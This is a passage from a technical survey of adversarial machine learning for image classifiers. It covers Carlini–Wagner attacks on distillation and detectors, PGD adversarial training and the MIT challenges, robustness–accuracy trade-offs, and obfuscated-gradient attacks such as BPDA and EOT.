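On ordinary networks, the improvement over older attacks depended on the norm. The ℓ0 attack changed 16 pixels on an average MNIST digit, compared with 45 for the version of the earlier attack used to evaluate distillation. Under ℓ∞, FGSM reached a randomly chosen target on only 42% of MNIST images and 2% of ImageNet images. A version of FGSM that takes many small steps did almost as well as the new attack, succeeding on 99% or 100% of images with slightly larger changes. In one extreme ImageNet case, Carlini and Wagner changed the label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel value. Their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but none took more than a few minutes per image.

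Carlini and Wagner also broke distillation by transferring adversarial examples from an ordinary network. They expected an example that fooled the first network by a wide margin to be more likely to fool the second. They trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and raised the required margin, κ, from 0 to 40. The transfer rate climbed steadily and came close to 100% at a κ of about 20. When the second network was distilled, the rate came that close only at a κ of 40. This test needs only the defended model's answers, not its gradients, so it also works on defenses that block gradients completely.

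Papernot and McDaniel, who had helped design defensive distillation, acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade it. They attributed this partly to gradient masking, their term for a defense that destroys the gradients attacks rely on without reducing the model's errors. They proposed a new version that kept the temperature at 1 and added an extra label for suspicious inputs. They tested it only on MNIST, called the evaluation preliminary, and found that the Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded at some settings of κ.

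### Ten ways to detect adversarial examples

Other researchers had stopped trying to classify adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten such methods from seven recent papers. They tested them against attackers with three levels of knowledge, following Biggio and colleagues:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
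- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector completely, including its weights.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the method and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute and relies on transfer.

Six of the ten methods were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know they were in use. One, by Metzen and colleagues, used a second network to inspect the classifier's inner layers. It caught 99% of the examples made with simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best trained version caught 81% but also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

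All ten detectors failed against an attacker with perfect knowledge. Five made the attacker's task no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images. For detectors that were themselves networks, Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an eleventh label. Its logit was (d + 1) times the highest of the ten ordinary logits, where d is the detector's own score, positive when it classifies the image as adversarial. If the highest ordinary logit is 10, a d of 0.5 gives the eleventh label a logit of 15, so the combined system labels the image adversarial. A d of −0.5 gives it 5, so the ordinary label stands. They then ran their usual attack on the combined system with an ordinary label as the target, so any successful image fooled both the classifier and the detector. A detector by Gong and colleagues, which had caught 98% of zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST, caught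 none of these. The average ℓ2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

Some detectors had relied on quirks of MNIST. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial digits differ from ordinary ones in statistical components that normally vary little. These components mostly reflect the pixels at the edge of the image, which are nearly always black in MNIST and which attacks tend to brighten slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Another method, by Feinman and colleagues, measured how closely an image resembled the training images of its class, as represented in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals 80% of the time.

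The most successful detector, also by Feinman and colleagues, switched off random neurons and ran the network many times. If the answers varied too much, it rejected the image. When Carlini and Wagner first tried to get around it with the eleventh-label method, it still caught 60% of the examples. They traced this to the way the detector computed its score, which again left no good value for c. They then looked for changes that would fool the network with many different sets of neurons switched off, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times larger than usual but were still invisible, and on MNIST they were close to noticeable. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

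Attackers with limited knowledge often succeeded too. Grosse and colleagues had trained a classifier with an extra "adversarial" label. An attacker who had only a substitute model, trained on different images, fooled the classifier 98% of the time with changes 4% larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network.

Seven of the ten methods came without published code, so Carlini and Wagner had to reimplement them, and they found the Metzen detector especially hard to train. Imperfect copies might explain some of the poor detection rates, but they are less likely to explain why attacks designed with full knowledge of each detector succeeded against all ten.

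### A minimum standard for defenses

After these results, testing a defense only against FGSM was weak evidence that it worked. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* recommends that designers test the defended model directly with an attack at least as powerful as the paper's own, and show that high-confidence adversarial examples from an undefended model don't transfer to it. It recommends the ℓ2 attack, on the grounds that a defense that stops it will stop the other two. The study of detectors adds that the tests must include an attacker who knows about the defense.

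Designers of defenses tested against the Carlini–Wagner attacks more readily than against attackers who know how the defense works. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested a defense that simplifies images before classifying them. It used the Carlini–Wagner attacks but left out attackers who adapt to the defense, and suggested that adapting would not be easy. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), Sharma and Chen broke feature squeezing in 2018 with a stronger attack.

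Other papers also used the zero-knowledge level. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) used Carlini and Wagner's figures to claim that its detector did better than existing ones when the attacker was unaware of it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues passed on the pair's regret and their request that others stop citing the study to support assuming an unaware attacker. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) still cited it for both the zero-knowledge and the perfect-knowledge attacker.

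APE-GAN, a defense that passes each image through a cleaning network before classifying it, was also vulnerable to a Carlini–Wagner attack, although its designers said it withstood these attacks and others. In *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*, a Berkeley dissertation, Carlini (2018) reports running the ℓ2 attack on the cleaning network and the classifier together. It succeeded on every image. The average change on MNIST was 2.17, compared with 2.04 for a network with no defense.

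## Training against worst-case inputs: projected gradient descent at MIT

Many early defenses stopped the attacks their designers had tested but failed against the next one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) instead specified the property they wanted, a low loss on every image within the perturbation budget, and trained networks to have it. Under the same attack, their best CIFAR-10 network classified 45.8% of test images correctly, compared with 3.5% for an ordinary network.

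### Attack and training in one objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss. The MIT group looked for weights that give a low worst-case loss instead:

minimize over θ: E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all permitted changes δ

The maximization inside the brackets is an attack on a network with fixed weights, and the minimization outside is training. Mathematicians call this a min-max or saddle point problem. Mądry and colleagues trace such problems to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them in the 1930s and 1940s. If training brought the true worst-case loss close to zero, no attack within the budget would succeed.

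FGSM solves the inner problem crudely, in one step, so when Goodfellow and colleagues added FGSM images to their training data in 2014, they were solving a rough version of the full min-max problem. In 2015, two other groups, Ruitong Huang and colleagues and Uri Shaham and colleagues, also posed min-max problems for neural networks, but they thought the inner problem might be too hard to solve and relied on one-step attacks. The MIT group's main contribution was to show experimentally that a stronger attack solved the inner problem well enough for training.

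### Projected gradient descent

That attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats a small FGSM step and returns to the permitted region after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. If a pixel has changed too much, projection under the ℓ∞ norm resets it to the closest permitted value. Under the ℓ2 norm, projection shrinks the whole change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had used a similar multi-step attack in 2016. The MIT group started from a random point within the budget, which let them run the attack many times on one image and keep the best result.

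For CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, so that it may range from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 103. Its path might look like this:

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Value after the step | Value after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | + | 107 | 107 |
| 3 | + | 109 | 108 |
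| 4 | + | 110 | 108 |
| 5 | − | 106 | 106 |
| 6 | − | 104 | 104 |
| 7 | + | 106 | 106 |

Projection takes effect at steps 3 and 4. The sign changes at step 5 because the gradient at one pixel depends on all the others, which have also changed. FGSM computes the sign only once, at the original image, so it would have moved this pixel straight to 108 or 92 and left it there. Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, so a pixel that starts at one end of its range can get most of the way to the other.

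### Why training on attacked images might work

In adversarial training, PGD attacks each batch of training images using the network's current weights, and the network then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images with their correct labels. Adversarial examples become less effective as the weights change, so PGD has to generate new ones for every batch.

It isn't obvious that this lowers the worst-case loss. Adjusting the weights can also change which δ is the worst, and the training step takes no account of that. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, gives conditions under which it doesn't matter. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss any permitted change can cause, and δ* the change that causes it. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and δ* is the only worst change, then

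∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the worst input. Suppose only two changes to an input are permitted, with losses of 2.0 and 1.5. A tiny adjustment to the weights moves both losses only slightly, so the first change is still the worst, and lowering its loss lowers the maximum.

Neural networks don't meet these conditions. ReLUs put kinks in the loss, where it has no gradient, and PGD finds only a local maximum, a point from which no small step increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems but argued that training will almost never land exactly on a kink. They also argued that a local maximum is still the worst point in some smaller region, so the training step at least makes that adversarial example less harmful.

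Their paper states, as a consequence of the theorem, that when several changes to an input are equally bad, training on any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. To see how the claim can fail, suppose a model has a single weight w, and the two worst changes cause losses of 2 + w and 2 − w, which are equal at w = 0. Training on the first change lowers w to, say, −0.1, which reduces that change's loss to 1.9 but raises the other's to 2.1. A smaller step would also raise the worst-case loss, though by less.

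*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a method by Latorre and colleagues that combines the gradients from several attacked versions of an image. On CIFAR-10, the method raised robustness faster early in training, but PGD training still did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalization (a common way of rescaling the values inside a network). Latorre and colleagues said that current theory could not explain this. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, by Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), proved that alternating between the best attack and the best response to it may never converge, even for a linear classifier. The theorem therefore motivates adversarial training, but the real support comes from experiments such as the MIT group's runs, in which the loss on attacked training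 images fell steadily.

### How close PGD comes to the worst case

The loss of a neural network can have many local maxima within the budget, and an attack might stop at one where the loss is relatively low. To see how much this mattered, Mądry and colleagues took five images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. For any one image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers, even though the runs ended about as far apart as random points in the permitted region. Each image seemed to have many adversarial examples, nearly all about equally harmful. Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks showed this pattern, but the losses were much lower after adversarial training.

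The group conjectured from this that no "first-order" attack, meaning one that uses only the gradient of the loss, would do much better than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist all first-order attacks. The group compared restricting attackers to first-order methods to the way cryptographers assume an attacker has limited computing power.

The conjecture does not rule out rare, isolated points with a much higher loss, as they acknowledged. All 100,000 runs also used the same method, so their agreement can't reveal a weakness they share. One such weakness is that a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong answer. Suppose one change to an input lowers the probability of the correct label to 30% and spreads the rest evenly over nine wrong labels. The cross-entropy loss is 1.20, but the network still gives the right answer. Another change leaves the correct label at 45% and gives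 one wrong label 55%, so the answer is wrong even though the loss is only 0.80. Between these two changes, an attack that maximizes the loss will select the first, which is harmless.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, criticize the min-max formulation partly because it replaces classification error with a surrogate loss. The choice of loss also affects testing. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that switching between losses during an attack lowered one CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 44.50%, compared with 46.62% for the best single loss.

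Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a defense that kept 89.48% accuracy against an improved version of PGD using cross-entropy. The same method reduced accuracy to zero when it used a loss based on differences between logits and aimed at particular wrong labels. Both attacks are first-order, so resisting PGD does not by itself imply resisting every attack that uses gradients. The MIT group had based the conjecture on ordinary and PGD-trained networks, where it has held up much better.

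The "guarantee" that Mądry and colleagues described depends on finding the true maximum loss, which PGD may miss. Certified training, which other groups were developing at the time, avoids this problem by minimizing a proven upper bound on the loss.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

For MNIST, the group trained a small network with two convolutional layers against 40 steps of PGD at ε = 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they used a much larger network and ε = 8/255. The table shows each network's accuracy under various attacks.

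| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD, one run (100 steps on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps from 20 random starts | 89.3% | not reported |
| Best transfer attack from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

An ordinary MNIST network of the same design had 99.2% accuracy on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM alone.

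On MNIST, random restarts reduced accuracy under a 40-step attack from 93.2% after one run to 90.4% after 20. The final losses may be similar from run to run, but when an image is close to the boundary between two labels, a small difference in loss can decide whether the attack succeeds.

The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Its first layer had 32 filters but used only three, each of which scaled the image and set every pixel below some threshold to zero. If the threshold is 0.5, an attacker who can add only 0.3 to a black background pixel can't change the filter's output. The network learned this thresholding during training. When the researchers built similar features into a network by hand and trained it normally, PGD fooled it on every test image.

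### One-step training and network size

Training on FGSM images takes far less computation than training on PGD images, but it did not protect against PGD when Mądry and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 with the same perturbation budget. The resulting network correctly classified 90.3% of clean images, 95.1% of those attacked with FGSM, and none of those attacked with PGD.

The network did better on FGSM images than on clean ones because FGSM uses the correct label to compute one particular change to each image, and the network can learn to recognize the pattern. Researchers call this label leaking. Tramèr and colleagues identified a related problem, which *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) summarizes. A network can reduce its loss on one-step attacks by learning gradients that lead the attack to easy examples, while harder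 ones remain elsewhere within the budget. PGD is harder to mislead because it recomputes the gradient at every step and starts from a different point each time. With small budgets the problem largely disappears, since the loss is nearly linear within them and FGSM finds almost the same examples as PGD.

Adversarial training also needs a larger network. The permitted changes to a data point form a box around it, and a straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through their boxes. Separating the boxes takes a more complicated boundary, which a small network may be unable to represent. The smallest MNIST network the group tried, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, learned to classify digits under ordinary training but gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

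On CIFAR-10, the MIT researchers compared a standard network with one whose layers were ten times wider. After PGD training, the wide network was more accurate on clean images (87.3% against 79.4%) and slightly more accurate under attack (45.8% against 43.7%). Its loss on attacked training images was about 50 times lower, 0.0218 against 1.11. The extra capacity had mostly helped it fit the training set, and did little to improve its accuracy on new images under attack.

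### The public challenges

Defenders usually test their own work, and they have little reason to keep looking for weaknesses once their attacks fail. The MIT group invited other people to attack its networks, opening a contest for MNIST in June 2017 and one for CIFAR-10 the following month. It kept the weights of both networks secret at first. In MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017), the group hopes that designers of later defenses will adopt the same format, to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

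On MNIST, the best outside entry in the secret-weights phase lowered accuracy to 92.76%. Florian Tramèr had earlier lowered it to 93.54% by running PGD against three adversarially trained copies of the network. On CIFAR-10, no outside entry appeared on the leaderboard during that phase, and the best result was the group's own.

These results suggested that hiding the weights gave considerable protection, but the entrants couldn't send queries to the secret networks. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) reports an attack that needed only queries. The attack reduced accuracy to 91.47% on MNIST and 47.16% on CIFAR-10, using an average of 233 and 569 queries per successful attack. The CIFAR-10 result nearly matches that of the standard 20-step PGD attack with full access to the network.

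After releasing the weights, the group kept a leaderboard of white-box attacks. The first MNIST entry, 100-step PGD from 50 random starts, reduced the model's accuracy to 89.62%. Twelve more followed over the next four years, and the last, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%. MadryLab stopped accepting entries in May 2022. On CIFAR-10, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, reduced accuracy to 44.03% with a version of PGD that uses alternative losses to aim at different wrong labels.

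Croce and Hein later tested both networks with a fixed set of four attacks and measured accuracies of 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10. Of the 49 non-randomized models they examined, 13 fell more than ten percentage points below their designers' published figures. The MIT networks fell by 1.12 and 3.00 points. On MNIST, the strongest of the four attacks uses no gradients. It reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while each of the two PGD variants reduced it to 90.57%. After years of attacks by people who knew everything about the networks, the original figures thus proved only slightly too high. The paper's remark that "secure neural networks are within reach" has held up less well, since the CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than half of the attacked images from the start.

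### Computing time and lost accuracy

Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, because both require computing a gradient through the whole network. Training with seven attack steps per weight update therefore takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Later researchers found more efficient methods. *You Only Propagate Once* (2019), for example, describes a faster form of adversarial training, and RobustBench lists its CIFAR-10 model at 44.83% robust accuracy, slightly above the MIT network.

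Adversarially trained models also make more mistakes on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy when they used the full training sets but raised it when they had few training images, especially on MNIST. A gain might be expected because attacked images serve as extra, harder training data.

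Tsipras and colleagues, also at MIT, argued that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and constructed a simple classification problem in which it provably is. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, say 10,000. Each weak feature equals 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the average has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak features.

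An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can shift every weak feature from 0.03 times the label to −0.03 times the label. The average then indicates the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so the attack barely changes it, and a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier can maximize both ordinary and robust accuracy on this task. After the attack, an input labeled +1 whose strong feature is correct looks like an ordinary input labeled −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Any classifier that classifies the ordinary input correctly must misclassify the attacked one, and the attacked kind is 19 times as common (95% against 5%). Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's ordinary error rate is at most δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have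 at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. More training data would not raise these limits. The MIT group later developed the idea of useful but fragile features into a general account of adversarial examples.

This may not apply to photographs. No classifier can be both accurate and robust on the constructed problem, but human vision suggests that one might be on photographs. Tsipras and colleagues answered that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks, and that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may still get part of their accuracy from fragile features.

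*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) offers a different explanation, a shortage of data. It constructs a problem in which the best possible classifier is both accurate and robust, yet adversarial training on a limited sample still lowers ordinary accuracy. Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that the trade-off might come from current training methods and not be inherent. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) contrasts this view with that of Tsipras and colleagues and notes that researchers had not reached agreement.

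Later results on CIFAR-10 support the replies. RobustBench lists an adversarially trained model with 93.68% clean accuracy, about one point below the ordinary model it lists. The robust model is a much larger network, though, and its designers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. Most of the eight-point loss in 2017 was evidently not inherent. A smaller trade-off may remain, since a standard network of the same size might do better on clean images.

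### The need for more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, looked at why the CIFAR-10 network was much less robust on test images than on training images. Under attack, it classified nearly all the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalize. The MNIST network had only a small gap between training and test accuracy under attack.

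Schmidt and colleagues, at MIT and Google Brain, compared how many examples a learner needs with and without an attack in a simple setting. Inputs have d features, and each of two classes forms a cloud of points around its own center. They chose the spread of the clouds so that one example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error when there is no attack. To keep error at 1% under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, a learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples. With fewer than roughly ε²√d divided by log d, no learning method does much better than guessing under the attack.

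A classifier learned from one example has weights that are mostly noise. The resulting errors largely cancel on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make them add up with small pixel changes, as FGSM does. Averaging out the noise in the weights requires more examples.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 did not, because rounding removes small changes. MNIST is unusually easy for the same reason, since its pixels are mostly black or white. Adding a thresholding layer to an ordinary MNIST network gave almost the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. A defense that works only on MNIST may therefore owe its success to the dataset. *It Is All About Data*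 (2023), a survey of later research, also describes work showing that the number of extra examples depends on the distribution of the data.

### Changes outside the training budget

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the changes it meets during training, and the protection may not extend much further. On CIFAR-10, accuracy declined gradually as Mądry and colleagues raised the budget above 8/255. On MNIST, it dropped sharply just past 0.3, probably because the network's learned thresholds were tuned to that value. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes a simpler attack that needs no gradients and just adds the same amount to every pixel or subtracts it. The attack revealed cases where the MIT networks did worse than networks without the defense.

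*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) makes only a limited claim for adversarial training, that it seems to work well in practice, at least against the norm used in training. The MIT group had initially been more hopeful. The first version of their paper reported that the MNIST network, trained only on ℓ∞ changes, also withstood ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5. This result was suspicious because changes of about that size can make a digit unrecognizable to a person.

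In a later version, Mądry and colleagues withdrew the claim after trying an attack from Bethge's group in Tübingen that uses only the network's final answers. The attack fooled the network with much smaller ℓ2 changes. The network was still more robust than an ordinary one, but much less robust than the PGD tests had indicated. Mądry's group suspected that the thresholding filters had hidden the gradients PGD needed.

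## Recognizing false robustness: obfuscated gradients

A gradient attack can fail because the model has no adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, or because the model's gradients don't help the attack find the ones that exist. Researchers call the second case gradient masking, and it makes a weak model look robust.

Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying an image. Raising a pixel from 0.46 to 0.47 changes nothing because both values round to 0.5, so the gradient is zero. Raising it to 0.56 changes the rounded value to 0.6 and may change the classification, but the zero gradient gives an attacker no reason to try that.

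Some networks learn to mask their gradients during training. Defensive distillation inflated the logits until the gradients rounded to zero, and networks trained on FGSM images learned gradients that misled the attack. Athalye and colleagues studied defenses whose design makes masking unavoidable, and called the effect obfuscated gradients. In a talk on the work, they denied that this was just gradient masking under another name, arguing that if it were, seven of nine new defenses would not have relied on it. But the reliance of those seven defenses is better evidence that their designers had failed to recognize the problem than that the problem was new.

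### Shattered gradients

Gradients are "shattered" when they are missing or wrong, either because the defense contains a step with no usable slope, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors. Guo and colleagues, for example, tried to remove adversarial changes by transforming each image before classifying it. Two of their five transformations, JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels, involve rounding.

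If g is the transformation and f the classifier, the defended model is f(g(x)). Its gradient is the slope of f at g(x) multiplied by the slope of g, which is zero or undefined. But the transformation has to leave the image looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x, and a function that simply returns its input has a slope of 1. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses this slope in place of the real one:

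∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

The attacker runs the image x̂ through the real defense, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and applies it to the original. In the rounding example, a pixel of 0.47 reaches the classifier as 0.5. If the loss there rises by 3 per unit of brightness, the true gradient is 3 × 0 = 0, while BPDA gives 3 × 1 = 3. The attacker therefore keeps brightening the pixel. Once it passes 0.55, it rounds to 0.6, and the loss rises by about 0.3.

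Researchers already used the same trick, known as the straight-through estimator, to train networks that contain rounding steps. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook from Tübingen, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) show that it takes only a few lines of code. Their JPEG step compresses and decompresses the image in the forward pass and returns the gradient unchanged in the backward pass.

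When g does not resemble the identity, the attacker needs a smooth function h that resembles g. The attacker uses h only to compute the gradient and still runs the forward pass through g. Using h for the forward pass too means attacking a different model from the one being defended, and Athalye and colleagues found that this made the attack many times less effective against one defense and completely ineffective against another.

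### Stochastic gradients

Other defenses make random choices each time they run, so the gradient keeps changing. Stochastic activation pruning, by Dhillon and colleagues, randomly switches off neurons in each layer, with a probability that depends on how active each one is. A gradient computed on one run therefore comes from a slightly different network than the one that classifies the image on the next run.

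Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye had introduced with other colleagues in 2017, aims to fool the defense on average over its random choices. If t is a random transformation drawn from a distribution T, then

∇ E [ f(t(x)) ] = E [ ∇ f(t(x)) ], with the average over t drawn from T

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients. An attacker can therefore draw several transformations, compute a gradient for each and average the results. Suppose the average gradient at some pixel is 1, and the random choices add noise with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging ten draws instead of using one reduces the chance of getting the wrong sign from about 31% to 6%.

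Athalye and colleagues broke stochastic activation pruning, which its designers had tested with only a single gradient step, by computing gradients over ten random draws at each step of their attack. They also had to fix a numerical fault, because the defense divided by numbers very close to zero and made the gradients explode. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at ε = 0.015 and to zero at ε = 0.031. Since an attack on a random defense might succeed through one lucky draw, they also ran a stricter count in which an image was broken only if the network misclassified it ten times out of ten. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 was still below 10%.

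The random resizing defense of Xie and colleagues did no better under the ten-out-of-ten rule. Its designers had attacked it by optimizing image changes over a fixed set of sizes and positions, and those changes failed on new ones. Two of Guo and colleagues' transformations were random and impossible to differentiate. One dropped random pixels and filled them in smoothly, and the other, called image quilting, rebuilt the picture from small patches of clean images. Athalye and colleagues attacked these by combining EOT with BPDA, and the classifier gave every image the wrong label they had chosen for it.

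### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A defense may also run a long computation on every input, such as an optimization with many steps. The gradient has to pass back through every step. If each of 100 steps multiplies it by 0.8, it shrinks to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size, and if each multiplies it by 1.2, it grows by a factor of about 80 million.

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify an image x, the defense searches for the z that brings G(z) closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead. The generator has learned to draw ordinary digits, so the designers expected G(z) to leave out any adversarial change.

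The remedy for such defenses is reparameterization. Instead of searching over images x, the attacker sets x = h(z) and searches over z. The function h has to be differentiable and satisfy

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

In other words, the defense leaves any image produced by h alone. The defended model's output is then f(h(z)), and its gradient never passes through the long computation. For Defense-GAN the natural choice of h is the generator itself:

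minimize ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

This is the Carlini–Wagner search with z in place of the pixels, and ℓ is a loss that is low when the classifier is wrong. The search took less than a minute per digit and required changes 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network. It always succeeded, so adversarial examples evidently exist even among the images the generator can produce.

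The attack nevertheless failed against the real Defense-GAN. The defense doesn't always find the closest z, so it turned the attackers' images into slightly different ones, which were no longer adversarial. Athalye and colleagues switched to BPDA, which fooled it on 45% of digits. Their limit on changes to the image was also generous. If they scaled this figure as they did their others, some of the changes had an ordinary ℓ2 size of about 4, while Goodfellow's 4 and 9 were only 2.83 apart. An early version of their paper listed Defense-GAN at 0% accuracy, based on the attack on a perfect version of the defense, but the final version gives 55%.

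PixelDefend has a similar design. It uses a model to estimate how probable an image is, and moves each input toward a more probable image nearby. Song and colleagues, who designed it, had dismissed an attack on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA avoided both problems by skipping the purification step when computing gradients, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%. So reparameterization never broke a complete defense in the study, and BPDA was more useful even against vanishing gradients.

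### Five warning signs

A designer may not notice that a defense obfuscates gradients, especially if the cause is numerical. Athalye and colleagues described five signs, each of which suggests that an attack has missed adversarial examples that exist:

1. **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** The iterative attack could take the same step and then improve on it. If it ends up with a worse result, it has probably become stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
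2. **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** An attacker with full access can run any black-box attack as well, so full access can't be a handicap. Transfer attacks often win here because they take their gradients from a different model.
3. **An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.** Such an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Only a classifier that gives every input the same label would survive.
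4. **Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** The test is to try 100,000 or more random changes within the budget. Any hit on an image that the gradient attack gave up on proves that there was something to find.
5. **A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.** Every change allowed at ε = 0.01 is also allowed at ε = 0.02, along with many new ones. If the success rate levels off well below 100%, the attack is failing to use the extra room.

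The third sign appeared in work by Ma and colleagues on detecting adversarial examples. Their detector used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a score computed from an input's distances to its nearest neighbors inside the network. When they added a term for lowering this score to the Carlini–Wagner attack, the new attack never succeeded, which they took as evidence that the detector was hard to evade. But the Carlini–Wagner attack puts no limit on the size of the change, so a success rate of zero pointed to a broken search. Athalye and colleagues traced the failure to the gradient, which accounts only for an image's current neighbors, while the image may need different neighbors to get a low score.

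They built high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier and ignored the detector, rather than repairing the attack. The classifier got 2% of these images right, and the detector accepted 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

### Thermometer encoding

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks that behave too much like linear functions. Four years later Buckman, Roy and colleagues, a group that included Goodfellow, tried to break this linearity by changing the form in which a network receives its pixels. The method they proposed in *Thermometer Encoding* (2018) replaces each brightness value x with a row of l zeros and ones:

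τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, 2, …, l

With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 is above the thresholds 0.1 to 0.6 and below the rest, so its code is 1111110000. As the pixel gets brighter, the row of ones lengthens like the mercury in a thermometer. Each entry changes only when the pixel crosses its threshold. Brightening the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, while brightening it to 0.71 turns the seventh entry from 0 to 1. The gradient at 0.66 is zero, so it can't be used to predict this change.

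PGD can't run directly on such inputs, so Buckman and colleagues designed an iterative attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), that searches over the encoded values. They used it both to test networks and to train them. Under this attack at ε = 0.031, a CIFAR-10 network with the encoding alone was 50% accurate, and one that also had adversarial training was about 80% accurate. They reported raising the state of the art on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16%.

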